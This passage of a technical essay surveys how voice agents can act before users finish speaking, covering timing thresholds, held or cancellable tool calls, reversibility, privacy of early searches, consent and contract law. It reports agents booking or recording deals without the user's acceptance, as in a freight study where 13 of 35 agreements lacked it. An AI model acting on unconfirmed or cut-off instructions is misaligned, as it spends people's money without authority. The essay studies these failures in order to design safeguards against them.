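Raux and Eskenazi's rule for when to speak can be adapted to actions. Here *P* is the probability that the user will add nothing that matters to the step the agent is considering, *C* is the cost of taking that step too early, and *W* is the cost of making the user wait, which is fixed for simplicity. The agent should go ahead when:

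*P* > *C* / (*C* + *W*)

The table applies this to three steps an agent might take after "Book me a flight to New York". The costs are invented for illustration. The waiting times are based on an assumed 50% chance that the user has finished when the silence begins, and on mid-turn pauses that are assumed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds.

| Step | Cost of a mistake, compared with waiting | Probability needed | Silence needed |
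| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for flights | 0.1 times | 9% | None |
| Answer aloud | 4 times | 80% | 0.69 seconds |
| Book the ticket | 100 times | 99% | 2.30 seconds |

No single threshold suits searching, speaking and booking. If the agent waits 2.3 seconds before every action, it will be too slow to answer. If it books as soon as it is ready to speak, there is a one-in-five chance that the user has more to say. With separate thresholds, it can search at once, say "New York, let me see" after 0.69 seconds, and book after 2.3 seconds. If the user pauses for 0.6 seconds and then changes New York to Boston, only the search is wasted.

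The probability can also differ between speech and action, because the details of an instruction may be final before the turn ends or may change after it. The user who gave an order number and kept talking had supplied everything the lookup needed well before the turn ended. Another user might finish a turn, listen to the agent's reply and only then remember that the meeting is in Boston.

One objection to separate thresholds is that they could mislead people. An agent that says "New York, sure" sounds as if it has agreed to book, and the user may hang up before it makes the booking. Before calling a tool, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime is allowed to say that work is starting, but not that it has succeeded, and its training penalises premature promises. The model's report also notes that a spoken promise is not proof that the agent has carried out the action.

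Developers can see that a mistaken booking is worse than a mistaken search, even if nobody knows exactly how much harm each does. That uncertainty is another objection to varying the threshold by tool, but a single threshold also relies on a judgment about harm, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even a rough division between tools that read information and tools that change something would be an improvement.

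The formula becomes less reliable as mistakes become more serious. Wrongly deleting photos that nobody can recover might be 10,000 times as bad as waiting, and the same assumptions would then require 4.6 seconds of silence before the agent acts. That figure depends on the longest and rarest pauses, which researchers have the least data on, and someone who stutters or is searching for a word may well stay silent for longer. Silence alone, however long, is therefore a poor reason to delete anything permanently.

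## Holding back, revising and cancelling early actions

An agent that prepares an action while the user is still speaking needs a way to change or drop it when the user adds something. Dialogue researchers worked out the basic operations for this more than fifteen years ago. Newer designs apply them to tool calls and differ mainly in when they let an action take effect.

### Add, revoke, commit

Schlangen and Skantze (2009), in *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing*, describe a dialogue system as a set of connected modules, such as a speech recogniser, a parser and a module that chooses actions. Each module passes on small pieces of information, called incremental units, before the user has finished. A module can add a unit when new input supports one and revoke it when later input rules it out. It can also commit to a unit, which guarantees that the unit will never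 be revoked.

In their example, a recogniser receives the start of a number and adds the word "four". When more sound arrives, "forty" fits better. The recogniser then has to revoke "four" as well as add "forty", because the parser may already be using "four". Each unit links to the units that support it, so later modules can follow these links to find and revoke everything that depended on "four".

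In the flight request, the recogniser adds the words "New York", the parser adds a destination, and the action module adds a search. When the user says "make that Boston", the recogniser has nothing to revoke, because the user did say "New York". The system has to revoke the destination first, and then the search that depends on it. A system that revises its plans only when the recogniser revokes words would miss this correction.

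A system can start preparing a response long before it commits to the words it has recognised. In Schlangen and Skantze's NUMBERS system, which takes down dictated numbers, the recogniser committed to its words only after two seconds of silence. The other modules used each word as soon as it arrived, so the system could still produce a backchannel within about 200 milliseconds.

When a system acts publicly, for example by saying "four" aloud, it also commits to that interpretation, even if the recogniser later revokes the word. Schlangen and Skantze suggest that the system should then correct itself, as a person would. A spoken correction won't undo a ticket purchase, so newer designs try to prevent conflicts between actions and revised input, or to catch them in time.

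### Holding state-changing tools until the turn ends

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools by hand into two groups. Tools that only read information can run while the user is talking, but tools that change something have to wait.

A language model receives the transcript a few words at a time. After each update, it reasons briefly, then issues a numbered tool call, pauses for more information, or answers. On receiving "Book me a flight to New York", it might issue call 1, a search, and call 2, a booking that depends on the search. The software starts the search at once but holds the booking. When "actually, make that Boston" arrives, the model can replace a call by issuing a new one with the same number, or remove it. The software discards the old search result if the model hasn't received it yet. If the model removes the search, the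 software also cancels the booking that depended on it.

The held calls run at the commit point, which requires two conditions:

- The system has received the final part of the user's utterance.
- The model has either issued a call with a higher number than any before it or paused. Both are signs that it has finished editing its earlier calls.

The idea comes from computer processors, which work ahead but hold back writes to memory until the instruction that produced them is final.

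With OpenAI's Realtime API, the method cut latency from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds on questions that needed several searches, and from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds on personal-assistant tasks. Accuracy fell slightly, from 71.6 to 71.0 percent on the search questions and from 54.9 to 53.2 percent on the assistant tasks. Holding back a call still preserves some of the time gained, because the model can work out the details of a booking before it has permission to make it.

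Those tests used written requests with timings from synthetic speech. Hooper and colleagues also collected 177 spoken requests from a team of 24 people, with fillers, clarifications and changes of mind. On these, two small open models were slower and less accurate with the method than with ordinary waiting. One model's accuracy fell from 22.0 to 13.6 percent, and its latency rose from 9.3 to 14.3 seconds. The researchers saw the models repeating actions. They report no results for the OpenAI model on these requests, so the small models may be part of the problem, but an agent most needs the method to work on hesitant speech.

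The commit point also depends on the endpointer. If a half-second timer closes the turn after "New York", the input looks like the final part of the utterance. The model has nothing left to edit, so it pauses. Both conditions are then met, and the New York booking runs. An agent that relied on OpenAI's silence mode would run the bookings it was holding at about half of the pauses in *TurnBench*.

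Holding calls prevents errors that occur while the turn is still open, and would have kept the $99.99 coffee maker out of the shopping cart. To also prevent errors when the endpointer ends a turn too early, a developer could keep each held call in the queue for some time after the endpointer fires, and reopen the request if there is any new speech. The wait could be longer for tools whose mistakes would do more harm.

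### Launching early and cancelling in time

Hu and Wang assume that an action stays cancellable for a short time after it starts. Their method, Repair-Aware Semantic Survival Gating (RASSG), can launch a state-changing action while the user is talking and then decide whether to let it finish. It works as follows:

1. The system launches the tool once three speech-recognition results in a row give the same details.
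2. While the tool runs, a small neural network estimates the risk that these details are wrong or that the user will replace them. Its inputs include the transcript so far, the pauses, the recogniser's confidence and the time since the details last changed.
3. If new details arrive before the action becomes irreversible, the system swaps them in and keeps any work that is still valid.
4. If none have arrived by the last moment at which cancelling would still work, the system compares the cost of continuing with the cost of cancelling.

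It cancels when:

*C*<sub>stale</sub> × *p* > *C*<sub>cancel</sub> + *β* × *g* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the details are wrong or will change. *C*<sub>stale</sub> is the penalty for letting an action with the wrong details become irreversible, and *C*<sub>cancel</sub> is the penalty for cancelling. *g* is the reusable work, in seconds, that cancelling would throw away, and *β* is the penalty for each second of delay. The formula multiplies the lost work by 1 − *p* because that work matters only if the details were right.

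Suppose *C*<sub>stale</sub> is 10, *C*<sub>cancel</sub> is 1, *β* is 0.5 and *g* is 2. If *p* is 0.20, the expected loss is 2.0 from continuing and 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.80 = 1.8 from cancelling, so the system cancels. If *p* is 0.15, the expected loss is 1.5 from continuing and 1.85 from cancelling, so the system continues. The two losses are equal when *p* is 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Rearranging the formula gives that threshold for any set of costs:

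*p* > (*C*<sub>cancel</sub> + *β* × *g*) / (*C*<sub>stale</sub> + *β* × *g*)

If eight seconds of work would be lost instead of two, the threshold rises to 36 percent. If the penalty for a wrong action is 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2 percent. If a mistake would be very serious, the system would cancel at almost any doubt, so launching early would gain little.

Checking at the last possible moment gives the user the most time to make a correction. The network can also respond to signs of a correction before it is complete. In the flight request, "actually" comes before "Boston", so the system could cancel the New York booking before it knows the new city. A method that waits for the replacement might receive it too late.

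Hu and Wang tested this on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which the speaker makes a correction. The rate of stale executions was 50 percent for the method that launches after two matching results and 3.15 percent for RASSG. The delays in the table start once the speaker has given the final details, so the delay for waiting includes the time taken by the rest of the speech.

| Method | Stale executions | Average delay when successful |
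| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the end of speech | 0.58% | 8.68 s |
| Launch after two matching results, with no risk estimate | 50.00% | 3.95 s |
| RASSG, launching after two | 16.86% | 3.27 s |
| RASSG, launching after three | 3.15% | 3.68 s |
| RASSG, launching after four | 0.88% | 4.45 s |

Compared with waiting, the standard version of RASSG saved five seconds but produced about 26 more stale executions per thousand corrected requests. If each one were a wrong ticket costing $200, these errors would cost an average of about $5 per corrected request. Few people would pay that to avoid a five-second wait. Hu and Wang preferred three matching results because a fourth adds 0.77 seconds for a smaller gain in safety, but the fourth looks worthwhile for purchases.

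RASSG did much worse on public datasets of recorded speech. Stale executions occurred in 57 percent of the recordings from Full-Duplex-Bench v3 and 54.65 percent of 2,145 correction requests from Audio2Tool. Waiting for the end of speech did little better on Audio2Tool, at 52.73 percent, because the software often misinterpreted even complete requests. Such misinterpretations accounted for 70 percent of RASSG's stale executions on Full-Duplex-Bench v3 and 96 percent on Audio2Tool.

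RASSG produced stale executions in 32 percent of the Full-Duplex-Bench recordings, which are of human speech, and 3.33 percent of the Audio2Tool requests, even when its final interpretation was right. The first rate is far too high for bookings. Waiting should have prevented these executions, since an agent that waits acts only on the final interpretation.

The tools in these experiments were also simulated. Each had a known running time and a fixed period in which cancelling always worked, and each acknowledged a cancellation within 20 milliseconds. A real airline might take several seconds to respond, charge a fee or refuse to cancel. Even an agent that predicted the user's correction could then be unable to stop the booking.

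### Saying only what every continuation shares

Speaking before the user finishes raises a similar problem, because an agent can't take back words the user has heard. In *SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the agent says only what would fit every likely ending of the user's sentence.

Suppose a customer says, "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether..." The customer may go on to ask about delivery, a return, an exchange or a cancellation. A language model writes four possible continuations, each with a plan for handling it. The software looks for a step that all four plans share, in this case looking up the order. The agent can start the lookup and say "I'll pull up the order" without guessing the rest of the question. If the plans share no suitable step, the agent stays quiet.

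The agent holds an early remark for at least 400 milliseconds before speaking it, while it prepares the audio and keeps reading the transcript. If the customer corrects or abandons the request in that time, or names a different order, the software blocks the remark for the rest of the turn. The agent makes at most one early remark per turn, and it doesn't carry out or announce a state-changing action before the turn ends.

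The first test used 72 unfinished requests with four possible endings each. The agent made an early remark that fitted the actual ending in 6.0 percent of cases, and it never made one that conflicted with the ending. When it used only the continuation that the model rated most likely, it made a fitting remark in 8.2 percent of cases, but some remarks conflicted. The average severity score was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 3. Using more than one continuation was therefore safer, but the agent rarely found anything to say, partly because writing the continuations took a median of 1.6 seconds. If this had taken no time, the agent would have made a fitting remark in 22.2 percent of cases.

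A second test, on 30 simulated customer-service tasks from *τ-Voice*, replaced the language model with fixed rules for common retail requests. The agent spoke early in 22 tasks, starting an average of 1.51 seconds before the customer finished, and made suitable early remarks in 21 of them. But it completed 16 of the 30 tasks, the same number as an agent that waited. Early remarks occurred in only 30 of its 369 turns with the customer.

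One version had no hold and no way to block the sentence. It completed 18 tasks and made suitable early remarks in 23. These differences are too small to rank the versions, so the test doesn't show that the safeguards help. The four continuations may leave out what the user goes on to say, and all four would probably miss a sudden change to Boston.

It is also unclear whether people want these remarks. Full-Duplex-Bench v3 defines a reply that begins 1.5 seconds before the user finishes as an interruption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether speaking at that moment is appropriate. The principle may be more useful for silent preparation. An agent could look up the order while the customer is talking, since it would need the order for every likely ending of the request, and say nothing until the customer has finished.

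### What each design gains and assumes

When the endpointer fires, Heartbeat Thinking, the system that put the wrong coffee maker in the cart, cancels any unfinished early work. It passes the completed results to a second model, which checks them against the whole request and discards any that no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues report that the system took 4.39 seconds to reach the final answer, compared with 6.90 seconds for a similar system that discarded work not finished within fixed time windows. Discarding results works for outdated searches, but it doesn't undo a purchase that has already been made.

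The table compares the four designs. Each team measured delay from a different point, so each design's times can be compared only with its own baseline.

| Design | Delay | Errors | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative Interaction Agents | 4.5 to 3.6 s; 7.6 to 4.4 s | Accuracy down 0.6 and 1.7 points | Lookups are harmless and the endpointer is right |
| RASSG | 8.68 to 3.68 s | Stale executions up from 0.58% to 3.15% on synthetic corrections | Actions stay cancellable for a known time |
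| SayWhen | Speaks 1.51 s before the user finishes; time saved not measured | Conflict in 1 of 30 tasks, never spoken aloud | The likely endings include the real one |
| Heartbeat Thinking | 6.90 to 4.39 s | Outdated or wrong results used in 4.0% of recordings | Early results can be discarded |

For an agent that spends money, holding back state-changing calls is the best default. It still saves time, and it doesn't require the agent to predict a correction or an airline to accept a cancellation. Early launch with cancellation makes sense for actions that are slow to start and easy to stop, such as preparing a long report. Heartbeat Thinking would be much safer if it also held back state-changing calls.

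### Which actions can be undone

All of these designs require knowing which tools are safe to run early. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them.

| Class | Example | If the user changes the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay a fee |
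| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy |

They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better language model can't recover a settled payment, but a developer can add a way to cancel, or move the irreversible step to the end of the task.

When a user changes a request partway through, Zhai and colleagues' agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It keeps everything before that action, undoes what it can from there on, and replans the rest. In simulated tasks, this matched the results of starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

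*Atomix* (2026) describes software that applies similar distinctions. It holds back an agent's effects where possible and releases them together when the plan is final. If the agent abandons the plan, the software drops the effects it hasn't released and tries to compensate for reversible ones that have already happened. It can't undo an irreversible message once the agent has sent it, so such messages have to wait until the plan is final.

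An action can be harder to reverse than it seems. According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if the system has a full record of that state, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A calendar invitation can fail the last condition within seconds. The agent can delete the event, but a guest may already have read the invitation and cancelled other plans.

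Undoing an action can also cause new damage. If an agent edits a shared file and then restores the old copy, it may erase a colleague's later work. In tests with files, Waghmare and Sufi found that merging the versions worked when the colleague had changed a different paragraph. When both edits affected the same text, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

They also classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They labelled 62.1 percent as read-only and 5.8 percent as exactly restorable. Another 21.5 percent went into the highest class, which includes anything that discloses information to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

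Developers can't rely on a tool's labels alone. MCP lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but under the standard, developers shouldn't trust these labels unless the provider is trustworthy. The labels also don't show whether an action can be undone, who can undo it or for how long. Even a database command that begins with SELECT, which is normally used to read data, can call a function that changes something.

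### Reading is not always harmless

Zhai and colleagues treat reading as harmless, and Hooper and colleagues let read-only tools run as soon as the model calls them. But a search sends the user's words to another company. Suppose a user says, "Find me a divorce lawyer... no, an accountant." An agent that searches at the pause sends the search provider a query that the user then withdraws. The agent drops the result from the conversation after the correction, but the provider keeps a record of the query.

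*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in text agents that anticipate the user's next request. In its example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, but it also searches for available apartments and loan rates in case the user asks about them next. The providers now have records that suggest money trouble, which the user never mentioned.

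In a test with 30 tasks, another language model tried to identify a sensitive topic from the records that providers would hold. It succeeded 44 percent of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97 percent when the agent also made early calls. The rate stayed at 97 percent when early calls were restricted to read-only tools, because the searches revealed the topic. The researchers wrote these tasks to expose the effect. In a larger test of 150 tasks planned by a language model, the success rate with early calls was only about 10 percent, though the read-only rule still didn't reduce it.

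Voice agents that run lookups early can waste many of them when users change their minds. Jung and colleagues let an agent on a phone make early calls only to read-only tools, and these calls cut the median wait for a reply from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. They also tested 24 requests with corrections, retractions or late changes of topic. The system made 21 early searches for these requests and used none of the results. As the researchers point out, no alarm or calendar entry changed. But all 21 searches went to an outside search service, which would bill for each one if it charged by the query.

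An agent has to apply privacy protection before it sends the call, since it can't delete what a provider has already recorded. Mohammadi and colleagues tested replacing sensitive search terms with general ones and using a local source instead of the outside service. In the 30-task test, these measures cut the success rate from 97 percent to 53 and 42 percent. An agent can also delay searches that it is unlikely to need. In a separate test, none of the measures clearly reduced the agents' success at their tasks, although the sample was small.

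A developer therefore needs to know where a lookup sends data and how much it costs, as well as whether it changes anything. An agent could safely check the calendar on the user's phone while the user is still talking. It should wait longer before sending a medical question to a search engine or paying for a background check, even though both only read information.

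## Consent given in unfinished speech

Someone who asks a voice agent to book a flight gives it permission to spend their money. If the agent stops listening partway through the request, it may be unclear what they have permitted and who has to pay if the agent books the wrong ticket.

### Does half a request give permission?

The case against acting on a cut-off turn rests on two premises:

1. An utterance authorises only what the speaker has settled on saying.
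2. When an agent cuts a turn off, the words it has heard do not show what the speaker has settled on.
3. An agent that acts on those words alone therefore acts without authority.

Listeners apply something like the first premise whenever a speaker stumbles. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a man who asks, "do you and your husband have a j- car". He expects the listener to see that "j-" is not part of the sentence "he is ultimately committed to". Similarly, a caller who says "New York... actually, make that Boston" is asking for a flight only to Boston.

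A caller who changes the city from New York to Boston in the middle of a request is still deciding what to permit, because people often work out what they want while they talk. A critic could argue that the caller really did want New York until the pause, so the agent had permission for 600 milliseconds and acted within that time. But wanting something is different from asking for it. The caller would be withdrawing permission only if they had finished the request, heard the agent confirm New York, and later thought of Boston.

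The second premise is weaker. If the agent has just read out a booking and the caller says "Yes, book it, and thanks for your", the missing word hardly matters. In other cases even a complete sentence isn't enough, because the caller may be about to add a condition. The premise is about evidence, which comes in degrees, so the conclusion is too strong. A caller who says "New York" and has nothing to add did authorise the booking, even if the agent only guessed that they had finished. A safer conclusion is that the agent doesn't know whether it has authority, which is reason enough to wait before taking an expensive action.

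### Permission from elsewhere

An agent may also have permission from an earlier, finished instruction. Suppose a household has told its assistant to reorder dog food whenever the supply runs low. If someone says "We're out of dog food" and pauses, the assistant can place the order at once. But the earlier instruction covers only the details it settled. If the speaker goes on to say "and the vet wants us to change brands", the household no longer wants the usual order. A user could also tell an agent not to wait for the end of requests about lights or music, and accept the occasional mistake.

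Permission can also be implied. Someone who starts to ask about flights to New York would rarely mind a search, however the sentence ends, but far fewer people would expect a purchase. Even a search can exceed the implied permission if it reveals something private to an outside company.

An agent needs permission even for an action it can easily undo, though it needs less evidence of that permission. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking has taken it without consent, even if the car comes back undamaged. People don't mind if a lamp comes on too early, because little is at stake. Undoing a booking is more of a burden, since the user has to notice the mistake and ask for the change.

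The argument survives these cases because it applies only to an agent that has nothing but the unfinished words to go on.

### How people reach an understanding

A listener may not understand even a finished request. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, describe each contribution to a conversation as joint work in two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. They continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion.

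They list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples in the table are invented replies to "Book me a flight to Boston".

| Evidence of understanding | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Continued attention | The listener stays attentive and says nothing |
| A relevant next step | "What day do you want to leave?" |
| Acknowledgement | "Mm-hm" |
| Demonstration | "So you need to fly to Massachusetts" |
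| Display | "A flight to Boston" |

People ask for more evidence of understanding when more depends on being understood. At dinner, someone who hears "Please pass the horseradish" can show they understood by passing it. But Clark and Brennan report that callers to directory enquiries in Britain repeated the telephone numbers they were given word for word more than 70 percent of the time. An agent that spends money is closer to the directory enquiries case.

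The first speaker also gets a chance to respond to the evidence. In one conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a man asks who evaluates a property. The woman answers that the building society's surveyor does, and he says, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". He could not have corrected her sooner, because her answer was the first sign that she had misunderstood. Under this model, the two people can tell that a question has been understood only after the asker lets the answer stand.

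When an agent responds to a request by immediately booking a ticket, the caller learns how it understood the request only after the money is spent. The caller could correct a mistake before then if the agent first said "Boston, on Monday" and waited for a reply.

An agent that waits for an objection instead of a reply treats silence as consent. Suppose it says "Boston, on Monday, booking it now" and goes ahead after two seconds of silence. In person, a silent listener who keeps looking at the speaker may well have understood. On the telephone, the caller might be checking a calendar, struggling to get a word out, or no longer on the line. The caller may even be about to refuse, since longer gaps in human conversation tend to come before refusals. Silence is reasonable consent only if the user has agreed to that rule in advance, and preferably only for small things.

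### What "yeah" accepts

In this model, someone who accepts an utterance claims only to have understood it. A trucker can understand an offer of 16,500 pesos and still turn it down. But the same short words can express either understanding or agreement. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* lists "uh huh", "okay" and "sure" among the ways to signal acceptance, and notes that listeners usually have to infer which purpose such words serve.

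During a read-back, "yeah" may just mean "go on". Clark and Brennan describe how speakers divide difficult information into instalments and check each one before continuing. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump asks, "Okay now, the small blue cap we talked about before?" The expert waits for the novice's "Yeah" before explaining where to put the cap, so the "yeah" can't have accepted that instruction.

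A voice agent could easily mistake an acknowledgement for consent. Suppose it says "One ticket to New York", the caller says "yeah", and it continues, "on June 1, for 640 dollars, with no refunds". If the software treats "yeah" as approval of the booking, it records the caller's agreement to a price the caller hadn't yet heard. Such responses may be especially common on the telephone. Clark and Schaefer cite a study of a collection of British conversations in which people followed answers with an acknowledgement such as "m" 50 percent of the time by phone and 36 percent face to face.

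One remedy is to count a "yes" only if it begins after the agent has played the whole read-back, including the price. Some impatient callers would have to repeat themselves, but that is a smaller problem than an unwanted ticket. The agent could also ask a question that "yeah" can't answer, such as "Which city should I put on the ticket?" This would be harder for people who find speaking difficult, so they should still be able to say "yes" or press a button.

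A clear, well-timed "yes" can still come from someone who isn't authorised to give it. Xu and colleagues stress that recognising a voice doesn't establish that the speaker may give a particular instruction. They also note that existing evaluations don't combine tests of spoken agents on the full range of denied, outdated, ambiguous and withdrawn permissions with measures of both unsafe actions and correct refusals to act.

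### Ways to confirm a request

Designers can choose among several forms of confirmation.

| Method | What the agent says | What the user has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit confirmation | "Shall I book the flight?" | Say yes or no |
| Implicit confirmation | "What time do you want to leave for New York?" | Object if the city is wrong |
| Read-back | "One ticket to New York on June 1, 640 dollars. Is that right?" | Check each detail and answer |

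An explicit question such as "Shall I book the flight?" gives the weakest protection when the agent has cut the caller off. A caller who has just changed New York to Boston will think of Boston and say yes, even if the agent still has New York. Implicit confirmation, such as "What time do you want to fly to New York?", reveals the wrong city without adding a turn, but the caller has to object while answering a different question. Reading the details back and asking the caller to confirm them gives the caller the best chance to notice the error, provided that the software takes those details from the booking it is about to make.

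Clark and Brennan give an example of a read-back that catches an error. A man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place, and the listener repeats "Forty-one". He says "Nine", and the listener corrects the number. The example shows how a read-back works, but neither of the two papers on grounding measured how many errors people catch this way.

How much reading an amount back helps depends on how carefully people listen. In the Spanish negotiation study described below, one agent's speech recogniser got about 13 percent of spoken amounts wrong. If the agent read every amount back and callers noticed four-fifths of the errors, 2.6 percent of amounts would remain wrong. If callers noticed only half, 6.5 percent would. These detection rates are invented for illustration.

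Confirmation also takes time. The agents in the negotiation study took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to respond. If the read-back lasts four seconds and the caller's answer half a second, a confirmation would add about seven seconds in total. That seems reasonable before a 640-dollar purchase but excessive before turning on a light. Implicit confirmation might add only the second it takes to say the city.

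If an agent asks too often, people may say "yes" out of habit. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, warns that users who grow accustomed to an assistant may approve transactions without checking them. This is a prediction without measurements behind it, but it is plausible enough to justify limiting read-backs to actions that cost money or are hard to undo.

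### Deals closed on "ok"

The most direct evidence of agents acting without consent comes from a November 2026 study of freight negotiation by Popoca Moran and colleagues. They work for Freight Technologies, whose software negotiates prices with trucking companies over WhatsApp. If the two sides haven't agreed after 30 minutes, a voice agent is meant to phone the trucking company and continue in Spanish.

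The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The Pipecat and LiveKit versions, both cascaded systems, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini. In the third, GPT-Live handled the conversation and passed tool calls to GPT-4.1 mini. All three had the same instructions and the same four tools, including one that recorded an agreement and ended the call.

A program played the trucker, using 47 lines that one of the researchers had recorded. In the main test of 77 calls for each agent, the trucker never spoke over the agent. A separate test of 15 calls for each agent added overlaps. Once the agent had been talking for a second, the program played a real interruption, such as "Listen, does that include the tolls?", a backchannel, such as "uh-huh", or nothing. For every agreement, the researchers checked whether what the trucker had said just before was an acceptance, a backchannel, a fragment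 of a line that did not accept the offer, or a line in which the trucker had not yet accepted.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Stopped at a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| On resuming, took the backchannel as an answer | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |
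| Agreements recorded | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Agreements without acceptance | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Of these, right after a backchannel over the agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 35 agreements lacked the trucker's acceptance. Five came directly after an "ok" or similar sound that the trucker had made while the agent was talking. The other eight followed either a fragment or a complete line in which the trucker had not yet accepted the offer. The study has no separate counts for fragments and complete lines, so it can't show how often a cut-off turn led to a deal.

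In one Pipecat call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen...", and the trucker said "Ok." The agent stopped talking 0.8 seconds after the "Ok" began and recorded a deal at 16,500 pesos 2.3 seconds later. It hung up just as the trucker began to speak again.

The trucker had heard only the beginning of the agent's message before saying "Ok." The software had not cut the written log to match the audio, so the log contains the whole message, which ends with the question of whether the trucker agrees to the amount and conditions, followed by "Ok." The exchange therefore looks like a proper agreement in the log, and the language model received what looked like an answer to its question. The recogniser had also dropped the words "eighteen thousand" from the trucker's previous line.

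The transcript also lost a self-correction in a scripted line where the trucker says, "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The words "five hundred" reached the language model in only 2 of 13 Pipecat calls and 4 of 13 LiveKit calls. In responses that showed which amount the agent had understood, GPT-Live always used the corrected amount, while the Pipecat agent used the old one in seven of eight and the LiveKit agent in all four. Even a careful rule about consent can't prevent this error if the correction never reaches the part of the system that applies the rule.

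Detecting an end of turn too early didn't always lead to a premature reply. During the main test, Pipecat's detector wrongly found an end of turn 513 times in the middle of the trucker's lines. But the software joined the pieces before answering, and the two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls. An agent can therefore recover from this error if it checks for more speech before responding.

The overlap test was small, and the researchers did not test statistically whether the agents differed in how often they closed deals without acceptance. One researcher classified how the agents resumed, and he could recognise GPT-Live by its voice. The researchers ran GPT-Live 18 days after the other two agents. A developer could change the default settings so that the two cascaded systems stop less readily, for instance by requiring several words before the agent gives way. Popoca Moran and colleagues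 point out that such an agent would also keep talking through a flat "no".

They propose a better safeguard, in which the tool that records an agreement checks in code that the trucker heard the final amount in full and accepted it with more than a backchannel spoken over the agent. The language model's instructions could include the same requirement, but a check in code still works when the model misreads the conversation.

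### A user's own assistant

Unlike the freight agent, which works for the other side of the deal, a personal assistant works for the user, and this can change who pays for a mistake. If someone's assistant books a flight to New York through an airline's website, the airline receives an ordinary order and cannot know that the user paused and then said "Boston".

US law mostly protects the airline in this situation. Every state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Under section 14, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Proskauer concludes that responsibility seems to fall by default on the person who used the assistant. The user could try to recover the money from the developer, but companies offering early products of this type disclaimed responsibility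 in their terms and even asked users to cover claims against them.

A user can therefore owe money for a ticket they never authorised. This does not refute the argument about consent, because the law has to divide a loss between a user who didn't agree and an airline that did nothing wrong, and the user at least chose the assistant.

### A merchant's agent and US law

If the caller was speaking to the airline's own agent, the airline's software cut the caller off, so the airline contributed to the error. Section 10 of the same Act deals with errors in automated transactions. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers "an error made by the individual" while using another party's electronic agent. The individual may cancel if that agent "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error".

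To cancel a mistaken transaction under the model Act, the customer must promptly report the error and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return what they received, and they can't have used it or benefited from it. A caller with the wrong ticket would have to contact the airline soon after noticing the mistake, and could not take the flight. The company can't remove this right to cancel in its terms and conditions.

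It is unclear whether this rule covers a cut-off. The caller said "New York" first, which might count as the individual's error. But the caller then corrected it, and the ticket is wrong because the endpointer ended the caller's turn too early. Under the Act's official comment, an error that results from the electronic agent is a system error, which this right to cancel does not cover. The caller would have to rely on any error-checking procedure both sides had agreed to use, or on the general law of mistake.

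Oddly, this gives customers a clear right to cancel when they make a slip, but perhaps not when the machine cuts them off. The caller could still argue that they never ordered a ticket to New York, because the airline's software took only part of what they said, though neither reading has been tested.

The wording also differs between states. Nevada's statute, *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error*, refers to "an error made in dealing with the electronic agent" and omits "by the individual". Courts have not tested this wording either. A court could read it to include the agent's errors, which would give the caller a right to cancel, or it could decide that only the caller "deals with" the agent, so the omission has no effect.

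The special right to cancel encourages companies to ask for confirmation, because a company that gives customers a chance to correct errors is no longer subject to it. The official comment gives the example of a screen that shows customers their order before they approve it. A spoken read-back should have the same effect if the caller can hear it and answer. The Pipecat call would be a poor example of this, because the trucker never heard the question that appears in the log. A court would need the audio as well as the transcript to judge whether an agent gave someone a real chance to correct an error.

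### European rules on orders and telephone sales

Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, requires sellers to give customers effective means to "identify and correct input errors" before placing an order electronically. Sellers must also acknowledge the order without undue delay. Two businesses can agree to waive these duties, but a seller can't ask a consumer to do so.

This duty applies before anything has gone wrong, so a consumer can show that the seller offered no way to correct a cut-off without proving who caused it. However, the Directive leaves the effect on the contract to national law, so a missing read-back might lead to a fine without cancelling the sale.

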